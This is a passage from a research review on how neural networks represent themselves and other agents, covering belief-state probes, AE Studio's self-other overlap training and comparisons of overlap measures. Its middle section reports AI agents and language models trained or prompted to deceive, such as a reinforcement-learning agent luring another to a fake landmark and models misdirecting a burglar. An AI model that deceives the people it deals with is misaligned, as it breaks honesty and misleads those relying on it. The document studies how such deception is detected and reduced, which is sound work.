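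Ehrlich and colleagues tested this with agents that have five memory states and three symbols. When the observer sees both agents' outputs, 8 dimensions capture 95% of the variance in the ideal beliefs. Hiding either agent's outputs raises this to about 22, even though the observer has less information. They then trained networks on five versions of the loop. Capturing 95% of the variance in the networks' activations took 16 dimensions on average with both outputs visible, 28 with U's outputs hidden and about 27 with T's hidden. Hiding an agent's outputs raised the number in all ten comparisons between networks trained on the same version.

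The effect did not appear consistently at a threshold of 80% of the variance. The networks that saw everything also used twice as many dimensions as the ideal beliefs require, so the count must include something besides the beliefs. Still, written text rarely reports everything that passes between people, so a model trained on it may need joint codes for characters whose exchanges are only partly reported.

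### Identical agents and a common update

The two agents in the main experiment follow different rules, so a network has to update its beliefs about them differently. Ehrlich and colleagues also trained networks on a loop of two mess3 agents with the same settings. Patching closed at least 96.5% of the gap for each agent. They did not test whether the networks use the same update for both agents.

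This loop would not be ideal for such a test, because the beliefs about the two identical agents differ. The belief about T covers three memory states, while the belief about U covers nine combinations of memory and pending output. The three mess3 processes in the experiment by Shai and colleagues are easier to compare because they had the same settings and no pending outputs. The network still represented each process in its own subspace, nearly orthogonal to the others.

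The three processes can be in different states at the same time, so the network has to represent its beliefs about them separately, as Fang's network had to do with two positions. If all three beliefs used the same directions, they would add together, and the sum would not identify which process was in which state. Because each process has its own directions, a probe trained on one would fail on another, so the code is agent-specific by the test of cross-agent transfer.

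The transformer could still share computation across the three processes. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows that attention can carry out a form of belief updating. In these mess3 processes, the probability of moving to each of the other states is 0.15, so each step without new evidence multiplies the differences between the observer's probabilities by 1 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.55. Because this factor is the same for all three processes, one attention head could weight past tokens in the same way for all of them and write the results into three subspaces.

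To test whether the transformer uses a common update for all three beliefs, an experimenter could silence one head or group of units at a time and measure the error in each belief. Silencing part of a common update should damage all three beliefs similarly, whereas if the updates are separate, it should damage only one. Comparing the shapes of the subspaces would not distinguish these cases, because identical processes have identical sets of possible beliefs, so a rotation could align their subspaces even if a different head computed each one. Repeating the silencing test on processes with different settings would show whether identical rules make sharing more likely.

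The same test could be run with interaction on the ring of agents, since all its beliefs have the same size. In the published version, however, every agent had different settings and kept the same place in the ring throughout. Even if the agents were identical, they would have to swap places during a sequence to show whether a subspace belongs to an agent or to a place.

### Why the number of agents depends on the description

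Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be written as two agents in a feedback loop. The proof starts from the chain rule of probability:

p(all x and y) = Πₜ p(yₜ | past) · p(xₜ | yₜ, past)

The first factor is a rule for producing y from what came before, and the second is a rule for producing x. Neither rule depends on future inputs, so each meets the definition of a transducer's behaviour.

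The theorem also applies to processes that nobody would describe as two agents. For example, a single weather system might produce a temperature and a rainfall figure each day. One "agent" could set the temperature in response to past rainfall, and the other could set the rainfall in response to the temperature. Together they would reproduce the weather records exactly. So being able to divide a process into agents is not evidence that the data came from separate agents.

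The number of dimensions needed depends on how the process is divided into agents. The invented agents may have to remember much of the past, which makes the beliefs about them large. If the weather system has four hidden states, an observer needs only three dimensions to track it as a whole, but would need 2 + 3 = 5 to track it as two agents with three and four states. The factored dimension is smaller than the joint dimension of the same two agents whenever both beliefs have more than one entry, so this comparison cannot justify the division. One has to compare the factored dimension with the dimensions needed by other descriptions of the process.

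Even a real loop can be described in several ways, because the order in which the agents act depends on where one cuts the sequence into pairs. With mess3 first and fractal2 second, the separate beliefs need 5 dimensions, but with the order reversed they need 9, because the pending output then comes from mess3 and has three possible values. The pending output counts as part of the second agent, so the contents of "the subspace for U" change with the cut.

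Ehrlich and colleagues knew the agents' rules and looked for the beliefs that follow from them. For a language model trained on ordinary text, nobody has a list of the true agents. It is also not known which division a transformer learns when several are possible. A useful control would be to train a transformer on a single process like the weather system, divide the process into two invented agents, and run the same probes and edits. If these worked as well as they did for mess3 and fractal2, finding one subspace per agent would show that the division is convenient for prediction, but not that the network distinguishes agents from other parts of a process.

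## Self-other overlap: measuring the distance and training it away

Researchers at the company AE Studio developed a method in which they give a network two inputs that differ only in whether they concern the network itself or someone else, measure how far apart the activations are, and train the network to bring them closer together. Unlike Ehrlich and colleagues' method, this does not require knowing the agents' rules. The AE Studio researchers hope this training will make AI systems less deceptive, because a system has to treat people differently from itself to deceive them.

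Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, define self-other overlap as the extent to which a model has similar internal representations when it reasons about itself and about others in similar contexts. They measure the lack of overlap as the mean squared difference between the activations:

D(A_self, A_other) = (1/n) Σᵢ (a_self,i − a_other,i)²

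Here a_self,i and a_other,i are the activations of unit i for the two inputs, and n is the number of units. Each training step runs the network on both inputs and changes the weights to reduce D.

### Two agents and a fake landmark

AE Studio introduced the method in a post, *Self-Other Overlap*, with a small reinforcement-learning experiment that the paper describes in full. A blue agent and a red agent move around an area with two landmarks, a goal and a fake. Both agents earn rewards for approaching the goal, but only the blue agent's input shows which landmark is the goal, so the red agent learns to follow the blue agent. If the red agent reaches the fake landmark, it gets stuck there.

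The blue agent's network has two hidden layers of 64 units and outputs a velocity. Its input consists of ten numbers:

- six for the relative positions of the goal and the two landmarks;
- two for the relative position of the red agent, which are zero if that agent is out of range;
- two that indicate whether the red agent has reached the fake landmark.

Carauleanu and colleagues trained two versions of the blue agent for 40,000 episodes each. The honest version earned rewards only for approaching the goal and went straight there. The deceptive version also earned rewards when the red agent was close to the fake landmark, so it first lured the red agent there and then went to the goal.

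To compute the overlap, the researchers waited until the red agent was out of range and recorded the activations of both hidden layers as A_self. They then changed the input so that the red agent appeared to be in range, and recorded the activations again as A_other. The overlap is −D, averaged over episodes. It was higher in the honest agent, and the researchers used it to classify agents as honest or deceptive:

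| Episodes per random seed | Number of seeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100–500 | 10 | 94% |
| 500–1,000 | 10 | 100% |
| 2,000–2,500 | 1,500 | 100% |

The 1,500 seeds are very unlikely to represent separately trained networks. Training one honest and one deceptive agent took 160 minutes, so training 1,500 pairs would have taken more than five months. The seeds probably changed only the episodes, in which case the perfect score comes from just two networks.

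The researchers then fine-tuned the deceptive agent for 10,000 episodes. They kept the reward for deception but added the loss

loss = D(A_self, A_other) + MSE(v_current, v_baseline)

The second term, intended to preserve the agent's abilities, is the mean squared difference between its velocity and the original deceptive agent's velocity for the same input. To evaluate the fine-tuned agent, the researchers counted how often it moved towards the fake landmark while the red agent was in range and the goal lay in a clearly different direction. They repeated the count with many thresholds for "towards" and "clearly different". For most thresholds, the fine-tuned agent made fewer deceptive moves than the original, and its behaviour was closer to the honest agent's.

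There is a simpler explanation for both results. The two inputs differ only in the red agent's position r, which is zero in the "self" input, so the sums in the first layer differ by

W_r · r

where W_r contains the weights on that position. The distance therefore measures how strongly the network reacts to seeing the red agent. The honest agent has no reason to react, because its reward does not depend on the red agent, whereas the deceptive agent cannot set a trap without reacting. Reducing the distance teaches the deceptive agent to behave as if it were alone, and an agent that is alone has nobody to lure. None of this requires the network to represent itself and the red agent in a common code.

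One could test this explanation with a third agent rewarded for leading the red agent to the goal. This agent would be honest but would have to react to the red agent. If its overlap were as low as the deceptive agent's, the measure would be detecting attention to others rather than deception.

### Recommending a room to a burglar

The experiments on language models use a story in which the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object and another an expensive one, and only the model knows which is where. Both want to steal the expensive object. Bob asks which room it is in, and the model has to recommend a room. Carauleanu and colleagues count recommending the room with the cheap object as deceptive.

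For training, they used pairs of unfinished prompts. In one pair, the first prompt says that the model intends to steal an object and breaks off where the model would recommend a room to itself. The second prompt puts Bob in the model's place. The researchers measured the distance at the output of the attention heads in a single layer: layer 19 in Mistral-7B, 20 in Gemma-2-27B and 57 in CalmeRys-78B. They fine-tuned each model five times and tested each result on 250 stories with new objects and rooms. They also measured the average distance in the models' MLP layers, which process each position separately:

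| | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | CalmeRys-78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers before | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| With a request to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After fine-tuning | 17.2% | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| Distance in MLP layers before | 0.107 | 0.527 | 0.593 |
| Distance in MLP layers after | 0.078 | 0.527 | 0.315 |
| General ability (MT-Bench) before | 7.26 | 8.81 | 8.96 |
| General ability (MT-Bench) after | 7.30 | 8.40 | 8.50 |

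Deceptive answers drop sharply with little loss of general ability, but the size of the drop does not closely match the change in distance. In Gemma, deception almost disappeared while the distance in the MLP layers stayed the same, although the distance in the attention layers fell from 11 to 7.67. In an earlier version of the paper, for a NeurIPS workshop, Carauleanu and colleagues trained Mistral to give similar output scores for the two prompts instead of similar activations in a hidden layer. The distance between its activations fell much further than in the later version, from 0.107 to 0.048, yet the rate of deceptive answers ended up about the same, at 15.9%.

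The effect carried over to stories with a different name, objective or wording, but was less reliable in two new stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room. Gemma and CalmeRys deceived Bob in less than 7% of cases in both. How far the training generalised in Mistral depended on details of the method. Mistral still deceived Bob in 99.7% of treasure hunts and 59.2% of escape rooms. With the workshop version's training, it deceived him in 57.8% of treasure hunts and 94.6% of escape rooms.

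In all these stories, the model and Bob want the same thing, so the room the model would recommend to itself is also the honest answer to Bob. A model that treats Bob as itself will give this answer, but so will one that has learned to name the room with the more valuable object. A story in which Bob wants the cheap object would be more informative, because a model that sent him to the expensive one would have learned something other than honesty.

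The model's explanations also suggest that its answers changed more than its reasoning did. In one example from the workshop version, the fine-tuned Mistral directs Bob to the correct room but adds that the plastic fork in the other room is a decoy to mislead others. Carauleanu and colleagues write that such explanations appear to be attempts to justify the honest answer after the fact.

### What a small distance can mean

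The crossed design shows what the distance leaves out. Let g now be +1 for the model itself and −1 for someone else, and let f stand for a feature such as distress. A unit's activations for a pair of inputs with the same f differ by

a_self − a_other = 2A + 2I·f

The average of the squared difference over f = +1 and f = −1 is

4(A² + I²)

The feature effect F has dropped out. With Frog as "self", the four invented units from the crossed design have these distances, and the table adds a fifth unit that never becomes active:

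| Unit | F | A | I | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress unit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offset distress unit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Frog-distress unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Frog unit | 0 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Silent unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distress unit and the silent unit have the same distance, although only the first encodes distress. The offset distress unit has a shared code for distress, but its distance is positive because it also carries an identity signal. Training that reduces the distance removes this signal along with any agent-specific code.

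To make the code for distress shared without removing the identity signal, one could penalise only the interaction:

loss = [(a_self,distress − a_self,calm) − (a_other,distress − a_other,calm)]² = 16I²

This requires four inputs instead of two. The training prompts in the burglar experiment always mention the intention to steal, so none of them corresponds to the calm condition.

A small distance can also result from similar wording. In the pair of prompts about recommending a room, 13 of the 16 words are the same, so many activations should be similar whatever the model represents. Several controls would help to separate the possible explanations:

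- Wording: compare the distance between the model and Bob with the distance between Bob and Oliver, in prompts where neither character is the model. Then reword one prompt in each pair without changing its meaning. If the distance rises sharply, the original similarity depended on the wording.
- Loss of identity: train a probe to tell whether a prompt concerns the model or Bob, and ask questions that have different right answers for the two. A model should still know, for example, that the user has a biological body and it does not.
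- A shared code: test cross-agent transfer between the model's cases and Bob's, then patch the feature from one into the other and check whether the answer changes accordingly.
- Side effects of training: reduce the distance between equally similar prompts that have nothing to do with self and other, by the same amount. If deception falls just as much, the content of the pairs does not matter.

Carauleanu and colleagues ran a test of the second kind. The model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. After fine-tuning, Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time. So the models kept the identity signal this question requires, although they may have lost it when making recommendations.

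Losing the distinction between self and other altogether could do harm. *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* studies models that begin to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Training a model with random labels for which texts it had written made this misbehaviour worse, while training it to recognise its own texts reduced it. This is only indirect evidence about overlap training, because recognising one's own writing is a different task from distinguishing oneself from another agent. *Don't Lose Yourself! Empathetic Response Generation via Explicit Self-Other Awareness* (2022) gives a more direct comparison. Merging its dialogue system's representations of its own and the other speaker's emotional and cognitive states made the system's replies worse and less varied.

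### One's own pain and other people's

Later work on pain in language models provides several of the missing measurements, though not for models given overlap training. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (*The Pain Axis*, 2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 open-weight models. They took the average activations for sentences about pain and subtracted the average for control sentences, such as those about fear or harmless bodily sensations. They then measured how far the activations moved along this direction in 420 short conversations.

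The direction's value averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean of all conversations when harm was aimed at the model, such as insults or repeated rejection of its work. It averaged 0.60 below the mean when the user was suffering, which was lower than in neutral conversations. The directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern, with higher values for the user's suffering. The same models can therefore appear to have a self-specific or an other-oriented code, depending on which feature is measured.

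To test whether wording alone explained the response, Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The response's rise above the neutral level shrank by about half, so the words alone cannot explain it. But the researchers read the activations just before the model replied, and they acknowledge that the direction may track the pain of whoever is currently speaking instead of the model's own. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions in this role-relative way.

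Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested the same direction in three of these models with matched sentences about pain in the first and third person. A probe trained on one kind of sentence almost always recognised pain in the other. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random pain sentence above a random control sentence, was between 0.93 and 1.00. By this test, the code is shared. But the first-person sentences moved the activations about twice as far along the pain direction:

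| Model | Rise for first-person pain | Rise for third-person pain | I / F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.5 | 17.3 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 115.6 | 61.3 | 0.31 |

The last column follows from the crossed design, in which the two rises are 2(F + I) and 2(F − I) for feature effect F and interaction I. The interaction is about a third as large as the feature effect, so most of the code is shared, but its strength depends on whose pain it is. Pronouns explain only part of this dependence, since the direction distinguished first-person from third-person pain with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.58 to 0.63 for control sentences.

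Ferrara also tested 20 quoted insults and threats, presented as addressed to the assistant, a coworker or the user. In the larger Qwen model, the response was strongest for the assistant in 15 of 64 layers, most of them between layers 8 and 19. In most later layers, it was stronger for the coworker or the user. Overlap training at one layer could therefore reduce a difference that has the opposite sign in other layers.

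### Does the method presuppose what it measures?

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, object that overlap training is based mainly on intuition and requires correctly identifying the representations of self and other. They propose modeling other agents with a network that starts from an agent's own weights and stays close to those weights. In their experiment, one agent had learned to collect food on a small grid. A system based on its weights observed a second agent, which was heading for an edge of the grid, and a decoy that moved at random. The system learned to imitate the second agent almost perfectly without labels identifying which of the two was the agent.

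This avoids having to find separate representations of self and other, but only because the system models others with a version of its own network, so much of the sharing is built in. The researchers also chose a starting agent similar in structure to the one it watched.

AE Studio argues for overlap training because it requires little knowledge of a network's internals. Researchers only have to write pairs of inputs and choose a layer, so the method could work on large models that nobody fully understands. Carauleanu and colleagues also cite brain scans. People who had performed extreme acts of altruism showed more overlap than others between responses to their own and other people's distress, while people with psychopathic traits showed less overlap in response to pain. These correlations in humans do not show that increasing overlap would make a network honest. The larger models showed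 larger reductions in deception, but a trend across three models from different families is weak evidence that the method scales.

The objection is more serious for the interpretation than for the training. Gradient descent can reduce the distance without anyone knowing what the distance consists of. But to conclude that the model now represents Bob as it represents itself, we must know that the pairs isolated the difference between those two representations and that the chosen layer carries it. For future work, the researchers suggest using the assistant and user labels as self and other. In a model with a role-relative code, these pairs would also have to swap who is speaking, or the training might mainly remove the distinction between speaker and listener.

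### Whether shared codes arise and last by default

Overlap training would be easier if networks already tended to share codes between self and other. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that they do, and that empathy is a by-product. An agent that learns from rewards has to use its internal representations to predict the value of situations it has never experienced. Representing "I am eating" and "someone else is eating" with entirely separate codes would take about twice as much memory and data as a common code for eating. With a common code, the two situations have similar representations, so the agent also assigns some of the value it has learned for its own meals to other agents' meals.

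AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that this spillover does not last. Tofu and feta look similar, so someone who likes one may expect to like the other, but will stop expecting this after tasting it and disliking it. Likewise, an agent that expects a reward when someone else eats will correct its prediction when none arrives. Byrnes accepts that the codes keep overlapping, because both situations involve the concept of eating. He thinks only the overlap in motivation disappears, unless a specific mechanism protects it from correction.

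A linear model shows how both parts of the argument work. Let the representations of the two situations be

h_self = s + e and h_other = s + o

where s is the shared code, and e and o mark who is eating. Assume that all three are at right angles and that e and o have the same length. The predicted value is w·h, where w is a list of weights that starts at zero. Suppose that the agent first learns only from its own meals, each with a reward of 1. Its prediction for another agent's meal is then

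|s|² / (|s|² + |e|²)

If |s|² = 3 and |e|² = 1, this is 0.75, so three quarters of the value spills over, as Millidge expects.

If the agent now sees its own and others' meals equally often, with a reward of 0 for others' meals, gradient descent corrects the average of the two predictions at a rate proportional to 2|s|² + |e|² = 7, and the difference between them at a rate proportional to |e|² = 1. The spillover eventually disappears, as Byrnes argues, but a large shared code makes this slow. The correction fails only if the identity signal is zero, in which case the agent predicts 0.5 for both kinds of meal. Overlap training pushes a network towards a zero identity signal. If overlap training stops but the rewards still favour treating others differently, even a small remaining identity signal could let the difference return.

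A small-model experiment could test the dispute in a network whose codes can change. An agent would earn rewards for its own meals and also watch another agent eat, which would not affect its rewards. A separate input would always show who was eating. During training, the experimenter would track how well a probe for eating transfers between the agents, how much value the network predicts for the other agent's meals, and whether the agent gives up food so that the other can eat.

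| Result after long training | Transfer of the eating probe | Predicted value of the other's meals |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Millidge | High | Stays above zero |
| Supports Byrnes | High | Falls to zero |
| Contradicts the claim that shared codes are the default | Low | Falls to zero |

The results would support Millidge's account of empathy only if the predicted value also affected the agent's choices. They would support his argument about efficiency only if narrower networks shared more, and that finding would also bear on Wyrick's hypothesis that too much capacity prevents shared codes. Testing untrained networks would show how much transfer exists before any learning.

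The experimenter should also introduce new foods late in training and let only the first agent eat them at first. If value spills over to the other agent's meals with each new food, an agent in a changing world could keep some spillover indefinitely, even though it corrects each case. If no value spills over, the agent has learned a general rule that other agents' meals bring it no reward, and Byrnes's correction would extend to situations the agent has never encountered.

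## How the measures of overlap compare, and when they mislead

Researchers have measured overlap between agents in different ways. Wyrick's Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index averages rises in activation, Fang and colleagues sorted units by mutual information, and the AE Studio researchers trained networks to reduce a squared distance. Their findings are hard to compare because such measures can give conflicting results even on the same recordings.

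Measures of overlap can disagree on the same data, as they do in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded 726 neurons in the hippocampus of 21 epilepsy patients, who used a joystick to chase one or two prey across a screen. For each neuron, an index measured whether activity varied more with one agent's position than with another's. The values clustered around zero, which suggests a shared code. But the main directions of activity for the patient's own avatar captured little of the activity for the prey, which suggests separate codes. A classifier trained to tell whether the avatar was on the left or the right was correct 73% of the time when applied to the prey that the patient went on to catch, but only 32% of the time for the other prey, well below the 50% expected by chance.

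### Counting and comparing units

The simplest measure counts units. If S_F is the set of units that respond to Frog's distress and S_T the set that respond to Toad's, then

set overlap = |S_F ∩ S_T| / |S_F ∪ S_T|

The Jaccard index is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It ignores how strongly a unit responds and whether its activation rises or falls, and it depends on the threshold for counting a response. It also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. In Omer and colleagues' study of bats, the overlap between place cells and social place cells was 13%, whereas about 17% would be expected if the two properties were independent.

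A selectivity ratio compares how much a unit varies for each agent:

sᵢ = [Vᵢ(Frog) − Vᵢ(Toad)] / [Vᵢ(Frog) + Vᵢ(Toad)]

Here Vᵢ(Frog) is the variance of unit i's activation across Frog's states. The ratio is +1 if the unit varies only with Frog's state, −1 if it varies only with Toad's, and 0 if it varies equally with both. The ratio adapts an index neuroscientists use to compare how much a unit takes part in two tasks. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* computes the same kind of variance for separate periods within each task, such as when a stimulus is visible and when the network has to remember it.

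The average ratio can be 0 because all units follow both agents or because equal numbers of units specialize in each, so one has to look at the whole distribution to tell which. The ratio also doesn't reflect which state a unit prefers. A unit can have a ratio of exactly 0 even if it becomes more active when Frog is in distress and less active when Toad is.

### Comparing directions and subspaces

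Let d_F be the list of changes in activation that Frog's distress causes, with one number per unit, and d_T the same list for Toad. Their cosine similarity is

cos(d_F, d_T) = d_F · d_T / (|d_F| |d_T|)

The cosine does not depend on the strength of the two signals, so it cannot be used to detect that a model represents its own pain twice as strongly as other people's. It also does not depend on each signal's baseline. Suppose a unit's activation rises from 0 to 4 when Frog goes from calm to distressed, and from 6 to 10 when Toad does. The cosine is 1, but a probe trained on Frog would put its threshold at 2 and classify Toad as distressed even when he is calm.

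Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, average such cosines over several pairs of conditions and call the result a parallelism score. They warn that a high score does not guarantee that a probe will transfer. For example, the noise may tilt the probe, or the signal may be much weaker in the test conditions.

A feature like position usually takes up several directions. Let the columns of Q_F be directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, that capture most of the variation with Frog's position, and let Q_T be the same for Toad. The cosines of the angles between the two subspaces are the singular values of the matrix Q_FᵀQ_T. Averaging their squares gives the overlap that Shai and colleagues used. Chericoni and colleagues instead calculated an alignment index:

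alignment = (variance for Toad captured by Q_F) / (variance for Toad captured by Q_T)

With ten directions per agent, the measured alignment was 0.15 between the avatar and the caught prey and 0.12 between the avatar and the other prey.

As in the monkey studies, two agents can share a subspace without sharing a representation, because the map of one agent's positions can be a mirror image of the other's. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports that networks trained on five decision tasks used largely overlapping subspaces for four of them while processing the task cue. The fifth task, which required working memory, had a nearly orthogonal subspace. The overlap means that one set of axes can describe the activity in all four tasks, but a single probe may not be able to read the same information in each.

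### Testing transfer

Cross-agent transfer tests directly whether one probe works for both agents:

transfer = ½ [accuracy(Frog → Toad) + accuracy(Toad → Frog)]

The arrows point from the agent used for training to the agent used for testing. Bernardi and colleagues call the general form of this test cross-condition generalisation performance, and average the results over every way of dividing the conditions between training and testing.

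Researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of two monkeys. The monkeys had learned which response each of four images required and whether it would earn a reward, and these rules switched without warning between two contexts. After an image appeared, an ordinary decoder could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but a decoder tested on conditions left out of its training performed at chance. Those neurons therefore distinguished the contexts, but not in the same way across conditions.

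Ordinary decoding is a weak test because a linear classifier can separate almost any grouping of a few points in a space with many dimensions. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to classify the handwritten digits 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. Eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and the task used only two of them. Yet classifiers reading the network's last hidden layer identified the groups with an average accuracy of 96% across all 35. When classifiers were trained on some of the digits and tested on others, they did significantly better than chance only for the two groupings the network had learned.

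A good transfer score does not show that the network uses the code. Bernardi and colleagues found that the transfer of context fell by 7 to 11 percentage points on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. Ordinary decoding fell nearly as much, by 5 to 7 points, but this drop was not statistically significant because the estimate was noisier. The results therefore do not establish that errors are more closely related to transfer than to decoding, which would have suggested that behaviour depends on the shared part of the code.

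Averaging can also hide a reversal. Chericoni and colleagues found 73% for one prey and 32% for the other, and the mean of 52.5% would look like no transfer.

### Two codes on which the measures disagree

The following invented codes each have four units:

| Code | Unit | Frog calm | Frog in distress | Toad calm | Toad in distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Reversed | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
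| Reversed | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Reversed | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Mixed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the reversed code, Frog's distress changes the four activations by (2, 2, −2, −2) and Toad's by (−2, −2, 2, 2). A probe trained on Frog adds units 1 and 2 and subtracts units 3 and 4. It gives −4 for a calm Frog and 4 for a Frog in distress, so the threshold is 0. It gives 4 for a calm Toad and −4 for a Toad in distress, so it is wrong about Toad every time.

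In the mixed code, the changes are (3, 1, −3, −1) for Frog and (1, 3, −1, −3) for Toad. Every unit has a feature effect, an agent effect and an interaction, so none would pass the test for a shared unit. But a probe that uses Frog's changes as its weights outputs −10 and 10 for Frog and −6 and 6 for Toad, so a threshold of 0 classifies the feature perfectly for both agents.

Counting a unit as responsive if its activation changes by more than 1.5, the measures give these results:

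| Measure | Reversed code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Set overlap | 100% | 0% |
| Selectivity ratios of the four units | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8 |
| Cosine similarity | −1 | 0.6 |
| Angle between subspaces | 0° | 53° |
| Cross-agent transfer | 0% | 100% |

Set overlap, the selectivity ratio and the angle all make the reversed code look more shared than the mixed one, although only the mixed code allows transfer. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would raise the set overlap of the mixed code to 100% without changing the code.

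For a probe of this kind, one can calculate when transfer works. Let m_F be the point halfway between Frog's calm and distressed activity, and m_T the same for Toad. Without noise, a probe trained on Frog classifies Toad correctly if

|d_F · (m_T − m_F)| < ½ d_F · d_T

The right-hand side is negative for the reversed code, so transfer is impossible. For the mixed code, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 6, so transfer succeeds. For the unit with activations of 0, 4, 6 and 10, the left-hand side is 24 and the right-hand side is 8, so transfer fails even though the cosine is 1. The formula shows why researchers should report the cosine and the agents' baseline levels along with transfer. A negative cosine suggests a reversal, while poor transfer with a positive cosine suggests an offset, which a new threshold for Toad would correct.

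The human recordings resemble the mixed code in that a probe transferred from the avatar to the caught prey even though their subspaces overlapped little. They also resemble the reversed code, because the direction that meant "left" for the avatar tended to mean "right" for the other prey.

Noise accounts for some of the apparent separation. The average similarity between a neuron's map for the avatar and its map for the caught prey was 0.13, on a scale where identical maps score 1. But maps made from two halves of the data reached only 0.22, so 0.13 is more than half of what was attainable.

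The positions in this task were also correlated, because patients steered towards the prey they wanted to catch, and two prey started at different edges of the screen. If the uncaught prey was often on the opposite side from the avatar, neurons could appear to encode its position in reverse. Chericoni and colleagues fitted each neuron's firing with all the positions at once, which should reduce this problem, but a fully crossed design would remove it.

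### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) do not compare units or directions at all. They compare which situations have similar activity. To use them on two agents, an experimenter presents the same set of feature values, such as a set of positions, for each agent. Let Y_F contain the activations for Frog, with one column per position, after subtracting each unit's mean. The similarities between all pairs of positions are then

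K_F = Y_Fᵀ Y_F

and linear CKA compares them with Toad's:

CKA = Σ (K_F)ᵢⱼ (K_T)ᵢⱼ / √[Σ (K_F)ᵢⱼ² · Σ (K_T)ᵢⱼ²]

The sums run over all pairs of positions i and j. RSA leaves out the comparison of each position with itself and calculates the correlation between the two lists of similarities. Both measures need several feature values. With only two, such as calm and in distress, CKA is 1 for any code that distinguishes them, and RSA has one pair, which is too few to calculate a correlation.

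Suppose units 1 and 2 encode four positions of Frog as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and units 3 and 4 encode Toad's positions the same way. The codes share no units, and a probe trained on Frog performs at chance on Toad. But the similarities between positions are the same in both codes, so RSA and CKA are both 1.

As with canonical correlation analysis, a high score therefore shows only that the network arranges the feature in the same way for both agents. The network may still use a different code for each agent.

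### What superposition does to RSA and CKA

A low score can mislead as well. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, studied two networks that encode more features than they have units. They write the activity of a network as

y = A z

where z lists the values of n features, y lists the activations of m units, and A is an encoding matrix with one column per feature. Each column is the direction of that feature. When m is smaller than n, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so features interfere with each other. The matrix

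G = AᵀA

records how much each pair of directions overlaps. The similarity between the activity for two inputs is

yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀ G zⱼ

Liu and colleagues assume that the features average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Averaged over many inputs, the feature values then drop out, and only the encoding matrices of the two networks, a and b, remain:

RSA ≈ CKA ≈ Σ (G_a)ₖₗ (G_b)ₖₗ / √[Σ (G_a)ₖₗ² · Σ (G_b)ₖₗ²]

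Here k and l index the features. The score depends both on which features the networks encode and on how they pack those features together.

This can reverse the order of two comparisons. In one example, two networks each encode the same three features in two units. One puts the features' directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the other at 0°, 60° and 120°. If only one feature is active at a time, either network's activity identifies the feature and its value. But some pairs of features that overlap positively in one network overlap negatively in the other, and the score is 2.5/4.5 = 0.56. Two other networks have three units each, with a separate unit for each feature. One encodes features 1, 2 and 3, and the other encodes features 1, 2 and 4. Their score is higher, at 2/3 = 0.67, even though they share only two features.

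Liu and colleagues found the same reversal on a larger scale in simulations with random encoding matrices. Each network encoded 1,000 features, and pairs shared between 70% and 100% of them. Some pairs with partly shared features scored higher than pairs with identical features, because the networks with identical features were more compressed. For independent random matrices, two networks with identical features have an expected score of roughly m/(m + n). With n = 1,000 features, that is 0.09 for m = 100 units and only 0.5 for m = 1,000.

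The features are still recoverable if few are active at once and there are enough units. To recover them, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which re-express activity as a few active features from a long list. When they trained the autoencoders on the true features, alignment rose to nearly 1. Without access to the true features, alignment was lower but still well above the score for raw activity.

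In further tests on layers of the image networks DINO and CLIP, the recovered features of one layer predicted the activity of the other layer better than raw activity did in most pairs. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because the autoencoders had twice as many features as there were units and were also explicitly trained to reconstruct one layer from the other's features. The features might therefore have predicted better even if superposition had not lowered the raw scores.

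### From two networks to two agents in one network

The theorem concerns two networks, so applying it to two agents inside one network extends it. One could treat Frog and Toad as the two systems, with matrices A_F and A_T for the directions in which the network encodes each agent's features. If the agents share a code, the matrices are the same and the score is 1, no matter how crowded the network is. If the matrices differ, the score again depends on how the features are packed together.

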